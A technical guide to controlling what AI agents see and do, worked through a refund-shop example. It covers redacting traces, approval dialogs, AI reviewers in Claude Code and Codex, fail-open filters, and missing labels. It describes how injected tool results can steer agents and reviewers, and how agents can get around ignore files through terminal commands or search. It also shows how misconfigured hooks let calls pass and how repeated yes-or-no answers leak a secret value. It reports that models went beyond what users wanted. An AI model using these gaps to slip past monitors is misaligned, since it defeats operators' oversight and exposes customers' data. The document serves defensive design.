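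The redacted trace therefore differs from what the model read. If a customer complains that the agent disclosed their email address, an operator may find only `<email-address>` in both the tool result and the reply, and so can't tell whether the agent sent that customer's address or someone else's. In the failed refund, a mask that removed the whole error detail would also remove the earlier payment of €30, which explains the failure.

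Pattern-based masks also miss anything their patterns don't match. LangChain's sample code for LangSmith searches for email addresses, phone numbers, full names, credit card numbers and US Social Security numbers. Its card pattern requires at least 13 digits, so it would leave `1881` in the trace, and it has no pattern for a fraud score. Its name pattern matches any two capitalised words in a row, so it would mask "Refund Failed". LangChain warns that the code is not exhaustive.

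LangSmith's built-in anonymiser searches only ten levels deep in nested data unless the developer raises the limit, so it could miss sensitive data nested more deeply. Developers can also attach a masking function to a single tool, and that function takes precedence over the general functions for hiding inputs and outputs. A developer who adds one only to shorten a tool's output may unintentionally turn off the company's general mask for that tool.

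OpenAI's SDK has one function that replaces the default trace processors, which send traces to OpenAI, and another that adds a processor alongside them. A developer who only adds a processor to send redacted traces to the shop's own server would still be sending the originals to OpenAI.

Sentry redacts data after receiving it, so the redaction hides details from people and agents who read the stored trace, but not from Sentry itself. For AI fields, its default rules remove email addresses, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a type of credential). Sentry applies fewer rules to these fields than to other data so that conversations stay readable.

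Redacting traces when they are read keeps the full record and gives each reader a suitable version. Operators can see the rejected row, while the debugging agent sees only the rule the row broke. This works only if every reader goes through the filter. If the shop puts its filter in front of LangSmith's MCP server, an agent with a shell and a valid login could still read the same traces unfiltered through LangSmith's command-line tool. Langfuse recommends its command-line tool over its MCP server for agents that can run commands, partly because they can select the relevant data before it enters their context. With either product, the key to the traces must be stored in the filter, and the agent should have access only to the filter.

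The shop could avoid both problems by writing two records. The full record would go to a store that only operators can open and would be kept for a short time. The other would contain only allowlisted fields and go to a separate project for agents. LangSmith and Langfuse can restrict access by project, so an agent limited to that project couldn't retrieve the missing fields by choosing a different tool. The shop would pay for more storage, and it would still have to protect and eventually delete the full record.

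### One failed refund, two views

For the refund of order 4471, the two records could look like this:

| Part of the trace | Operator | Debugging agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, times and outcome | All | All |
| Customer's message | Full text | Withheld |
| Arguments of both tool calls | Order number | Order number |
| Result of `get_order` | All seven fields | Order number and status |
| Error from `refund_order` | Full text | Rule `total_within_price`; new refund 60.00; earlier refunds 30.00 |
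| Printed output | Full text | Withheld |
| Reviewer's comment | "Third damage claim this year" | Withheld |
| Evaluation score | 0 out of 1 | 0 out of 1 |

The debugging agent can work out from its version of the trace that the tool tried to refund the full price without subtracting the earlier refund. It can then find the calculation in the tool's code and propose a correction. The card digits, the fraud score and the reviewer's comment would not have helped with the diagnosis, and the customer's message might have contained a prompt injection.

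The two amounts matter more. With only the class of error, the agent could have determined that the database rejected a row, but not why. It might then have suggested removing the rule, which was the only thing that kept the shop from overpaying by €30.

The operator still has to do part of the work, because only the staff note shows that a colleague made the earlier payment by phone. The operator may want to confirm that the payment was genuine before anyone retries the refund.

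To produce the agent's version, the shop needs code that recognises this error and extracts the rule and the two amounts. For an error it doesn't recognise, the code should pass on only the error's class, even though the agent will then be unable to explain some failures. For example, if an unusual character in the customer's message had crashed the tool, the agent couldn't identify the cause. The operator could then read the message and release the relevant part for that one run.

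## Approval requests: what the approver, the agent and an AI reviewer see

Suppose the operator confirms that the earlier payment was genuine, and a developer corrects the calculation. The refund agent then asks again to refund order 4471, this time for the remaining €30. The shop requires a person to approve any refund on an order with a fraud score above 80. This order's score is 82, so the harness holds the refund as an approval request. The record of that request contains the fraud score and other facts that the shop withheld when the agent looked up the order, so letting the agent read the whole record would undo the earlier filtering.

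### The fields of an approval record

For this refund, the shop could divide the record as follows:

| Field | Example | Approver | Agent | AI reviewer, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund an order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full arguments and their effect | Order 4471, €30.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Origin of the data | Damage claim from the customer, amount from the payment system | Yes | No | The source, without the customer's text |
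| Recipients | The card ending in 1881 | Yes | No | Whether it is the original card |
| Policy triggered | Fraud score 82, limit 80 | Yes | No | The rule it has to apply |
| Reviewer's identity | A named employee | Yes | No | No |
| Reason | "Third damage claim this year" | Writes it | A code for the next step | Only if it affects a later request |
| Decision | Refused | Makes it | Yes | Only if it affects a later request |

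The approver usually needs to see more than the agent does, because the approver has to judge whether the agent's proposal is right. The approver needs evidence independent of the agent's explanation, since a planted instruction may have shaped both the explanation and the request. The shop withholds some of the most useful evidence, such as the fraud score and the staff note, from the agent.

The approver may not be able to judge a call from its arguments alone, either. If the agent calls `refund_order("4471")`, the approver sees neither the amount nor the card, because the payment system determines both. The harness should look them up before it asks for approval, and check them again before it runs the refund in case either has changed.

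Even the approver doesn't need every field. Nobody needs the customer's email address to judge this refund, and if the request contains a payment key, the dialog can show the placeholder instead. The agent doesn't need the approver's name, which it might pass on to an angry customer.

### What approval dialogs show

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a harness show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, so that the user can notice if private data is about to be sent. It also says that the harness should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and that a person should always be able to refuse a call. These are all recommendations, so a harness that runs every call without asking still conforms to the specification.

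This advice works best when the person using the agent is also the one who should approve its actions. In the shop, the user is the customer, who would approve every refund, so the harness has to send the request to an employee instead.

In ChatGPT, the server's developers influence how a request looks. OpenAI requires three hints in each tool's description, which for `refund_order` could be:

```json
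"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

The first hint means that the tool does more than read or compute. The second means that the tool might delete or overwrite user data, in which case ChatGPT should ask for explicit approval. The third means that the tool publishes something or reaches outside the user's account, and it prompts ChatGPT to summarise the impact before asking for approval.

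The hints describe the tool, not the individual call, so a €3 refund and a €3,000 refund have the same hints. The server also supplies the hints itself, so a malicious server could mark a payment tool as read-only. MCP therefore requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. OpenAI adds that the hints affect only how ChatGPT frames the call, so the server must still check whether the caller is allowed to make it.

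Labels can make an approval request more specific. When Microsoft's sample policy for Teams requires a person to approve a message, the request lists only the recipients who aren't already authorised to see the contents. If a channel has forty members and only Marco isn't authorised to see the sales figures, the approver sees only Marco's name.

The sample, however, identifies these people by user ID, a long string of letters and digits that would mean little to most approvers. A developer should replace the IDs with names. Microsoft also suggests showing where untrusted data came from. Its label format allows this for individual arguments, so a dialog could mark a message's text as untrusted and its recipient as trusted.

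An approver may also need to know why the request needs approval. When a company requires approval for a connected tool, Anthropic gives the developer's approval function the reason "Your organization requires approval for this tool". This distinguishes a company rule from the agent's own caution, but it doesn't explain what the company was worried about. For the refund, a reason such as "fraud score 82, limit 80" would be more useful.

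### Do fuller dialogs improve decisions?

Microsoft expects dialogs with this extra information to be more effective but reports no test with users. The closest evidence is a study of ordinary prompts, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

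The approval prompt showed the dangerous command, so displaying the arguments, as MCP recommends, wasn't enough to make most testers stop it. The testers worked in an artificial environment and may have been less careful than with their own code. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing these prompts with an AI reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The extra context in a plan might help users judge it, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The difference therefore doesn't show that fuller dialogs catch more dangerous actions. A direct test would show some approvers only the call and others its origin and recipients as well, then compare how many bad requests each group refused.

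Without such a test, it seems sensible to show the few deciding facts first and the rest on request. Paperclip, a platform that organises AI agents like a company under a human board, uses this kind of layout. Its approval requests begin with a title, a short summary, the recommended action and a list of risks. Paperclip's *require board approval before spend* advises agents to keep that list short, and puts any additional fields under "See full request". For the refund, the first screen could show the amount, the card, the fraud score and the earlier payment by phone, with the customer's full message one click away.

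### Separate views for the agent and the operator

Showing the approver more fields is safe only if the agent can't fetch the same record. Three platforms differ in how fully they separate what the approver sees from what the agent can access.

The payments company Stripe lets businesses mark an API key as belonging to an agent. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, refunds requested with such a key need approval by default. The agent receives an `approval_required` error while Stripe submits the request for review. A designated reviewer opens the details in Stripe's dashboard. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the refund, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the call.

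The requester can attach a written justification, for example that a named customer asked for help. An approver should treat this text as the agent's claim, since Stripe doesn't describe checking whether it is true. Stripe doesn't list which fields of the request the agent's key can read back, so a developer should test that before relying on the separation.

Paperclip defines who may decide on a request more clearly than what the agent and the board may each read. *Authentication* describes different credentials for agents and the board, and only the board can approve, reject or send back a request. After a decision, Paperclip wakes the agent with just the request's ID and status. But the full approval record, as described in *Approvals*, also contains the proposal, the board's note and the ID of the person who decided. Paperclip masks sensitive values in the proposal but doesn't document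 a reduced version of the record for agents.

Agents with access to the company can also read the comments on a request, so an agent may see an employee's comment such as "third damage claim this year". It is safest to assume that agents can read the board's note too.

Vauchflow, a small service for issuing vouchers, documents tighter limits in *Agent approval queue*. It holds certain actions by agents for approval and returns an ID, a status and an expiry time. An agent's key can look up only the requests that agent made. If the agent tries to open another agent's request, Vauchflow replies "not found" to avoid revealing that the request exists. Operators can list all requests, and owners and administrators can decide them.

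This separates access by record, however, and Vauchflow doesn't document any difference between the fields an agent and an operator see when they open the same request. To protect personal data, it leaves the full text of a request out of every API response. An operator who works through the API may therefore have to decide without seeing the full request, and the documentation doesn't specify whether the dashboard shows more. The queue applies only to agent keys, so an agent that holds the shop's ordinary secret key by mistake can create or delete things without approval.

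The shop would probably have to build the separation by field itself. Its full record would go to the operator's login, while the agent's key would receive only a reply such as this:

```json
{
  "request": "ap-731",
  "decision": "refused",
  "next": "HAND_TO_STAFF"
}
```

As with tool results, an allowlist should produce this reply.

### What an AI reviewer reads

Some products send approval requests to a second model instead of a person. Claude Code does this in auto mode, and Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describe what each reviewer receives:

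| Material | Claude Code's reviewer | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups such as file searches | The relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | The relevant ones |
| Additional context | The project's instruction file and, before some destructive commands, the state of the Git repository | Occasional read-only checks of its own |

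Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the AI reviewer doesn't read the agent's messages or tool results. The agent might use its messages to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action, and injections usually enter through tool results. Anthropic also shows the reviewer each command without the agent's description of it.

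If the shop used such a reviewer and the staff note told the agent to refund ten other orders, the reviewer would never read the note. It would see a request to refund order 4471 and ten commands to refund other orders, and could conclude from these that nobody had asked for those ten refunds.

Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the reviewer on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the reviewer worse, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge. A reviewer that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

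The version Anthropic chose missed 17 per cent of 52 such cases and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but read too much into the user's words. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Seeing tool results would not have prevented that mistake, because the reviewer had misinterpreted the user's message.

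Without tool results, the reviewer can't tell where a value came from. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`, the agent may have found that ID in a query or invented it. Similarly, when a forced deletion in Claude Code targets a variable whose value appeared only in earlier output, the reviewer blocks the command until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it.

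The €30 refund could cause the same difficulty if the agent had to supply the amount, since the customer never mentioned it. Claude Code lets developers attach information for the reviewer to a tool result, in a field called `classifierContext`. The shop could use this field to pass on the earlier refund total from its database. It shouldn't copy the staff note into the field, because any instruction planted in the note would then reach the reviewer.

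Reliable context of this kind seems to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Part of that improvement may be specific to these attacks, since Apollo had shared some of them with Anthropic. But in a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the reviewer also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

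Codex's reviewer can trace the €30 to its source because it reads the relevant tool results, but those results may also contain an injection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer refused 99.3 per cent of synthetic injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. The rate fell to 90.2 per cent when deletions and data tampering were included, although the researchers considered most of the additional misses minor. In other tests, people and AI systems found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

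In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, whose reviewer doesn't see tool results. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83 per cent succeeded. With no reviewer, the rates were 0.09 per cent for the Claude models and 19.03 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The main models therefore account for nearly all of the difference, and the test can't show which reviewer had the better inputs. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

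User messages are important evidence for both reviewers, but they can be lost. If a user tells Claude Code to wait for a review before deploying, the reviewer reads that instruction in the conversation each time it checks an action. When the harness shortens a long conversation, it may delete the message and, with it, the restriction. A fixed rule that denies the action would still apply.

Delegation can also make an unauthorised task look legitimate. When one agent assigns work to another, its instruction appears where the user's message would normally be in the second agent's conversation. Claude Code's reviewer therefore checks the task before the handover, while the original conversation is still available. It also reviews the second agent's actions once that agent finishes, and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

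An AI reviewer can also consider a person's earlier decision. In Codex, a user can select a denied action and allow one retry. The reviewer sees this permission when it examines the retry, but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### What a refusal reveals

Telling the agent why an action was refused can help it correct itself. When Codex's reviewer refuses an action, it returns its reason, and Codex instructs the agent to find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They don't compare this with refusals that give no reason, so it isn't clear how much the reason contributes.

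According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the only reason Claude Code now gives for blocking an action in most sessions is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the reviewer scores the action's severity without writing an explanation. Some sessions use a model that writes a short explanation. The fixed text protects privacy because it can't contain a private value, though Anthropic doesn't present it as a privacy measure.

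Users can also see too little. Claude Code's notice of a denial leaves out the command, and its list of recent denials shows a shell command by the description Claude wrote. A user who looks only at the list therefore sees a description that the AI reviewer didn't see, instead of the command the reviewer judged. Users should open the conversation and read the command before allowing a retry.

How much a reason can disclose depends on what the reviewer has read. Claude Code's reviewer mostly reads material that is already in the agent's context, so its explanation could add little beyond the company's rules and its list of sensitive systems. The shop's approver has read the fraud score and the staff note. These are four possible replies to the agent after the approver refuses the refund:

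| Reply | What the agent can do next | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Fraud score 82, third damage claim this year" | Stop and explain the refusal, possibly to the customer | The score and the customer's history |
| `FRAUD_LIMIT` | Stop and hand over the case | That the score is too high |
| `HAND_TO_STAFF` | Hand over the case | That an employee must deal with it |
| "Refused" | Guess, try again or stop | That the shop won't allow this request |

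The third reply is the best choice because it gives the agent a useful next step, and the full reason stays in the operator's record. The same approach works for requests that the agent can correct. In one of Paperclip's examples, the board asks an agent to reduce a budget, and the agent can comply without knowing why the board wants to spend less.

A code still reveals its cause if the shop uses it for only one purpose. If `HAND_TO_STAFF` always means a high fraud score, it reveals as much as `FRAUD_LIMIT` would. The shop should use it for several situations, such as missing documents, legal disputes and unusually large refunds. The shop can give the full reason when the agent is allowed to know it, as with the €30 that a colleague had already repaid.

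A refusal without a reason reveals the least per request, and FlowSeal's one-word checker relies on this. But an agent that isn't told what to change may keep submitting slightly different requests, and each answer gives it more information.

### How yes-or-no answers add up

The shop lets the agent learn whether a customer's credit covers an exchange, but not the amount of the credit. Suppose the credit is a whole number of euros from 0 to 1,023, which gives 1,024 possible values. Someone who has obtained another customer's order number asks the agent about items at different prices. Each time, the agent asks the shop's software whether the credit covers the price. If the credit is €613, ten answers are enough to find it:

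| Price | Does the credit cover it? | Possible credit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| €512 | Yes | €512–1,023 |
| €768 | No | €512–767 |
| €640 | No | €512–639 |
| €576 | Yes | €576–639 |
| €608 | Yes | €608–639 |
| €624 | No | €608–623 |
| €616 | No | €608–615 |
| €612 | Yes | €612–615 |
| €614 | No | €612–613 |
| €613 | Yes | €613 |

Each yes-or-no question halves the number of possible values, so ten questions reduce 1,024 values to one. In general, if every reply is one of *m* possibilities, *n* replies can distinguish at most *mⁿ* values. With four possible replies, five answers could be enough, because 4⁵ is also 1,024. A shop that replaced "no" with codes for "slightly too expensive" and "far too expensive" would help the agent suggest another item, but would also reveal the credit sooner.

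Limits on repeated refusals wouldn't necessarily stop this search. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last fifty reviews. These limits are meant to stop an agent that keeps pushing for a forbidden action. In the search above, the "yes" answers were as informative as the refusals. There were only five refusals, never more than two in a row, so the same limits in the shop's software would not have interrupted the search.

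The shop should therefore count every answer about a customer's credit, including the positive ones, and keep one total across all of that customer's orders. If it allowed three answers before an employee took over, the search above would still leave 128 possible values. Stripe has a related control that can require approval for payments once the number of requests in a given period exceeds a threshold.

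The shop could also check the credit only after the customer has committed to a particular exchange. A "yes" would then complete the exchange and use some of the credit, so the person asking couldn't just try the next price.

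## When redaction fails or a label is missing

Software that limits what an agent reads can fail, so someone has to decide in advance what happens when it does. Edge Delta sells tools for monitoring computer systems. Its agents investigate outages by reading logs, which often contain passwords and keys, so a redaction layer masks these secrets before every model call. According to *What the Model Never Sees* (Asan, 2026), the agent sends the prompt unredacted if the layer fails completely.

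### Edge Delta's decision to fail open

The layer scans the whole conversation, including tool arguments, tool results and the agent's earlier replies. It runs each pattern separately, so if the one for card numbers crashes, the layer reports the fault and keeps masking other secrets, though card numbers may get through.

Asan, an engineer at Edge Delta, argues that a fault in data protection should weaken only data protection. If the protection layer failed closed, any bug that broke it would stop the agent, possibly during an outage, when engineers need the agent most. A malfunctioning system may also produce the kind of strange log text that breaks a redaction pattern.

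The main argument for failing closed is that a disclosure is harder to repair than a delay. Engineers can read the logs themselves while the agent is stopped, but once a password has reached the company that hosts the model, they have to replace it. Failing open also helps attackers. Someone who can get text into the logs, for instance by submitting a web form, could look for input that crashes the layer. If the layer failed closed, the same attack would only stop the agent.

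Suppose redaction fails once in every 1,000 calls. Over a million calls, a system that fails open sends 1,000 unredacted prompts. If one prompt in 20 contains a secret, about 50 of those prompts disclose one. A system that fails closed stops 1,000 calls instead, and an investigation that takes 50 calls has about a 5 per cent chance of being interrupted.

Retrying the redaction once would reduce both figures from 1,000 to about one if the failures were random. But if a particular log line causes the crash, the retry will fail too, and so will every later call that includes the line.

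If Edge Delta's agent can't look up which kinds of secret a customer wants masked, it instead uses the last known settings for up to a day. Asan says an error here does little harm because the agent may mask slightly too much, which is true if the last known setting was "on". But if the customer had only just turned redaction on, the old setting could leave it off.

Redaction can also disclose a value when it works as designed. Edge Delta replaces each secret with a placeholder that includes the first eight characters of the secret's SHA-256 hash, so the model can tell when the same key appears in two logs. Asan writes that nobody can reverse eight characters, but as with the digests in execution traces, this is true only for long random values. The layer also masks US Social Security numbers. There are at most a billion of those, fewer than the roughly 4.3 billion values that eight characters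 can take. Unless the layer hashes each number together with a secret key, which Asan doesn't mention, someone could hash every possible number and would usually find only one that matches.

### Fields and labels a filter doesn't recognise

Edge Delta chose to fail open, but many systems do so without anyone deciding that they should. There are five common causes:

- Data arrives in a field that the filter doesn't know or examine.
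- A label is missing.
- The filter crashes or times out.
- The harness ignores the rule.
- The agent can reach the same data by a second route.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models, provides examples of the first two. Barking Iguana's *Preventing Data Exfiltration Through an LLM* explains that Bedrock's guardrails can mask personal details in text but do not inspect tool arguments, tool results or tool definitions. If the refund shop moved a customer's email address from the prompt to a tool result, Bedrock would stop masking it without raising an error.

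In two of Bedrock's interfaces, the filter for prompt attacks checks only text inside special tags, so developers have to wrap the user's text in them. A tool in Microsoft Agent Framework also loses its protection if it has no label.

### Claude Code hooks that crash

A hook is a check or other program that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, such as before a tool call. Suppose the shop's developers use Claude Code to test their refund tools, and a hook stops it from opening real customers' orders. They could configure the hook like this:

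```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "mcp__shop__.*",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "node",
            "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check-order.js"],
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `onFailure` line requires version 2.1.295 or later. Without it, most failures of the hook let the tool call continue, subject to Claude Code's usual permission rules. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives these outcomes:

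| What happens to the hook | Default | With `"onFailure": "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| It exits with code 2 | Call blocked | Call blocked |
| It exits with code 1 and prints no valid JSON | Call continues | Call blocked |
| Its script is missing | Call continues | Call blocked |
| It times out | Call continues | Call blocked |
| Its `matcher` matches no tool | Call continues | Call continues |

Unix programs usually report failure with exit code 1, so a developer could easily write a check that detects a forbidden order and exits with code 1 but doesn't block the order. Claude Code displays an error message, but the user has to notice it.

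The problem in the last row is harder to detect because the hook never runs, so it produces no error. If the developers write `mcp__shop` instead of `mcp__shop__.*`, Claude Code looks for a tool named exactly `mcp__shop` and finds none. The hook can also miss its tools when a plugin supplies the server, because the tool's name then includes the plugin's name.

A safe default in one place can cause an unsafe outcome in another. Some hooks send the proposed call to a web service for checking. Claude Code includes an access token in the request only if the developer has listed the token's variable. If the developer forgets, Claude Code sends an empty value instead. The service would probably reject the request, and by default Claude Code would treat the rejection as a failed hook and continue with the call.

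The default also varies between computers. On Windows without Git Bash, a hook that runs its command through a shell can block the call when it fails, even if `onFailure` is unset. After Git for Windows is installed, the same failure can let the call continue. The hook above starts `node` directly, so without the `onFailure` line its failure could still let the call continue. It is therefore safer to set `onFailure` explicitly. The option isn't available for checks that run as tools on an MCP server, and if that server is disconnected, the call continues.

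### Exclusion rules in GitHub Copilot

Companies can tell GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to ignore certain files. In August 2026, GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* stated that Copilot CLI and the agent mode in code editors did not support these exclusions. So even if a company had excluded `secrets.json` correctly, its developers' agents could still have read it.

GitHub has since fixed part of this problem. *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (GitHub, 2026) announced on 2 September that both products now apply the rules. The announcement doesn't mention agent mode in editors, so companies should assume that the August limitation still applies there until they test it.

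Exclusions also do not apply to symbolic links (files that point to other files) or to repositories on remote file systems. GitHub warns that an editor may indirectly pass on information from an excluded file, such as the definition of a function that another file uses.

A bug had the same effect in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarised confidential emails despite a valid policy that should have prevented it. GitHub, by contrast, had documented its limitation, so an administrator who reads the documentation can work around it, for example by keeping secrets out of the repository.

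### Second routes around Cursor's ignore files

Cursor blocks its agent from reading files listed in `.cursorignore`, but Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools run outside these controls and may still read them. If the shop lists `customers.csv`, Cursor's file reader won't open it, but the agent may be able to print it with `cat customers.csv`.

Users have found that Cursor does not consistently enforce `.cursorignore`, which lists files its agent should not read. A user of version 2.4.31 reported in *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool* that Cursor's text-search tool could still read the listed files. Terminal commands were blocked only some of the time. A reply in another forum thread, *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions*, called the problem with terminal commands a known limitation. It recommended requiring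 approval for every command and never pre-approving ones that print files, such as `cat` and `head`. Approval helps only if the user recognises what a command will read.

Docker's *Ignoring files* describes a more consistent rule, under which the agent's file tools refuse any path listed in `.agentsignore`. Docker follows symbolic links and simplifies paths before checking them, so the agent can't reach a listed file by spelling its path differently. It also hides the list itself, because the list would show the agent where to look.

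Docker's agent uses `.gitignore`, a list of files that Git should not track, to decide which files to leave out of listings and searches. The agent can still open these files by name, but developers who see that a file is missing from its listing may wrongly conclude that the agent can't read it.

Filtering an agent's output can leave sensitive information exposed elsewhere. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* warns against filtering only what users see, since the agent also writes to its memory, logs and other agents. Amazon's memory service for agents removes personal details from long-term records by default but keeps the original text in short-term memory. Bedrock's optional log of model calls stores the original request even when a guardrail has masked it.

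### Allowlists and denylists when a tool changes

Suppose the shop's developers add ten fields to `get_order`, and two of them, the customer's date of birth and home address, are sensitive. Until someone reviews the new fields, the old lists treat them as follows:

| | Old denylist | Old allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensitive fields | Disclosed | Withheld |
| Eight harmless fields | Available | Withheld |
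| How the shop finds out | Perhaps never | The agent can't do something |

The allowlist is safer, but the agent may need one of the eight missing fields. If one records whether anyone has already refunded part of the order, the agent may pay twice or send every case to an employee. The shop can shorten the delay in classifying new fields by logging the names of withheld fields without their values, or by refusing to release a new version of the tool until someone has classified each new field.

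Allowlists work poorly for free text. Edge Delta can't list in advance every harmless phrase that might appear in a log, so it searches for a list of thirteen kinds of secret and passes the rest. The list omits names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, because engineers need to know who made a change and which machine failed. For an agent that reads customers' complaints, the same list would miss most of the private data.

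A denylist can miss a secret even when the right category is on the list. Edge Delta, for example, has to guess which values to mask within its listed categories. Its card rule masks a number only if it has a known issuer, a valid length and a correct check digit, because a looser rule would also mask order numbers. Its rule for labelled tokens lets short names like `sa-token-prod` through, since they identify a secret without revealing it, but masks long ones in case they are passphrases.

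### Default denial and permission-aware search

An allowlist can also cover actions. The AWS and SANS specialists quoted by Help Net Security consider default denial of tool calls the most important pattern for securing agents. A policy engine, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, checks each call and refuses any that no rule permits. For the refund agent, the rules could be:

```text
allow get_order      if the order belongs to the customer in the conversation
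allow refund_order   if the same is true and the amount is still owed
deny  everything else
```

The agent can't use a newly connected tool, such as one that exports customer records, until someone writes a rule allowing it. This protects the shop even when the model follows a planted instruction, but it doesn't filter the results of permitted calls, so `get_order` still needs an allowlist of fields. The harness must also treat a missing answer from the policy engine as a refusal, or the protection will disappear if the engine crashes.

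Bedrock offers a search that fails closed. A company can have Bedrock collect each document's access permissions, and the application then passes the user's email address with every query. Barking Iguana explains that a query without a user identity returns nothing, and no user can find a document with no recorded permissions.

The search does not verify the email address it receives, so the application should take the address from the user's login. If the model supplies it instead, an attacker could persuade the agent to search as the head of HR. The search also leaves out documents that have no access label, without warning the user. An employee who asks about parental leave may be told that the company has no policy, when the policy exists but someone forgot to record who may read it. The application should log unlabeled documents so that an administrator can correct them.

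### Unlabelled tools in APPA

Companies that gradually adopt labels have to decide how to treat the tools they haven't labelled yet. Trusting these tools by default means every forgotten label leaves a security gap, while distrusting them means a single harmless tool can block much of the agent's later work. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) treats the missing label as unknown and resolves it only when an action depends on it.

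APPA combines known labels much as FIDES does, but it keeps a separate list of sources whose labels are unknown:

```text
state = (known label, unlabelled sources)

when an action depends on a missing label:
    if a registered rule can label the source within its limit:
        combine that label with the known label, then check the action
    else:
        refuse the action
```

Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking tool and nobody labels it. The refund agent can read that the parcel has been delivered and then look up the order. But issuing the refund requires trusted data, so APPA needs the missing label when the agent tries to issue it. The shop could register a rule that accepts the tracking result only if it is one of five standard delivery statuses. Without such a rule, APPA refuses the refund.

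Kravchenko and colleagues call such a rule a cast and prove that it can never loosen the known label or exceed its own limit. A cast can still assign the wrong label, though. If it labels a false delivery status as trusted and its limit allows that, the refund goes through.

APPA also checks each tool call twice. Before the call, it works out which label the context would have afterwards. Checking only the current label would allow a tool to read a confidential file and email it in one step. After the call, APPA examines the result before adding it to the context.

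When APPA refuses an action, it lists the permitted ways to proceed. The agent might need to complete an earlier step, get approval for that one call, or have a temporary copy of itself read the untrusted text. The copy can return only limited answers, such as yes or no, a number within a range, or a choice from a list. An injection could still make the copy give a false answer, as with FIDES's isolated model.

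Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench simulates common attacks on agents, and Bench-Corp is a set of 20 office tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. They compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES in Microsoft Agent Framework. The ranges below cover the different models and prompts.

| Benchmark | System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
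|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | APPA | 64.2–76.7% | 0% |
| AgentThreatBench | FIDES | 24.2–74.2% | 0–30.8% |
| Bench-Corp | APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| Bench-Corp | FIDES | 36–46% | 26–35% |

The Bench-Corp comparison favours APPA because the FIDES configurations had no rules for several things the tasks test, such as sending a message exactly once. On AgentThreatBench, both FIDES configurations completed more tasks than APPA with DeepSeek's model, although some attacks on them succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA, but these runs repeat only 44 tasks.

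The results provide better evidence that APPA's help after a refusal works. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 87 to 89 per cent of the Bench-Corp tasks. The rate fell to 35 per cent without the list of ways to proceed, and to 56.5 per cent without temporary copies. No attacks succeeded in either case, so refusal alone kept the agent safe but prevented it from completing many of the tasks.

There is less evidence for APPA's treatment of missing labels. Kravchenko and colleagues list the mechanism that each Bench-Corp task tests, and no task is listed as testing how APPA handles unlabelled tools. The case for this treatment therefore depends mainly on the proof and the quality of the casts.

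### Testing for silent failures

The usual way to test an agent's defences is to attack it, but that can miss a broken filter. When Kravchenko and colleagues tried AgentDojo's attacks on an unprotected agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, none succeeded in 160 runs, because the model ignored the planted instructions. With a model like this, a filter that does nothing gets a perfect score. A better test breaks the control on purpose and checks what reaches the model:

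| Cause | Test | Safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown field | Add a field with a random value to `get_order` | The value doesn't reach the model |
| Missing label | Remove the permissions from a test document and search for it | The search returns nothing and logs the gap |
| Broken filter | Rename the filter's script; in a second run, delay it past its time limit | The harness stops the call or withholds the data |
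| Ignored rule | Request an excluded test file in chat, agent mode and the command line | Every mode refuses |
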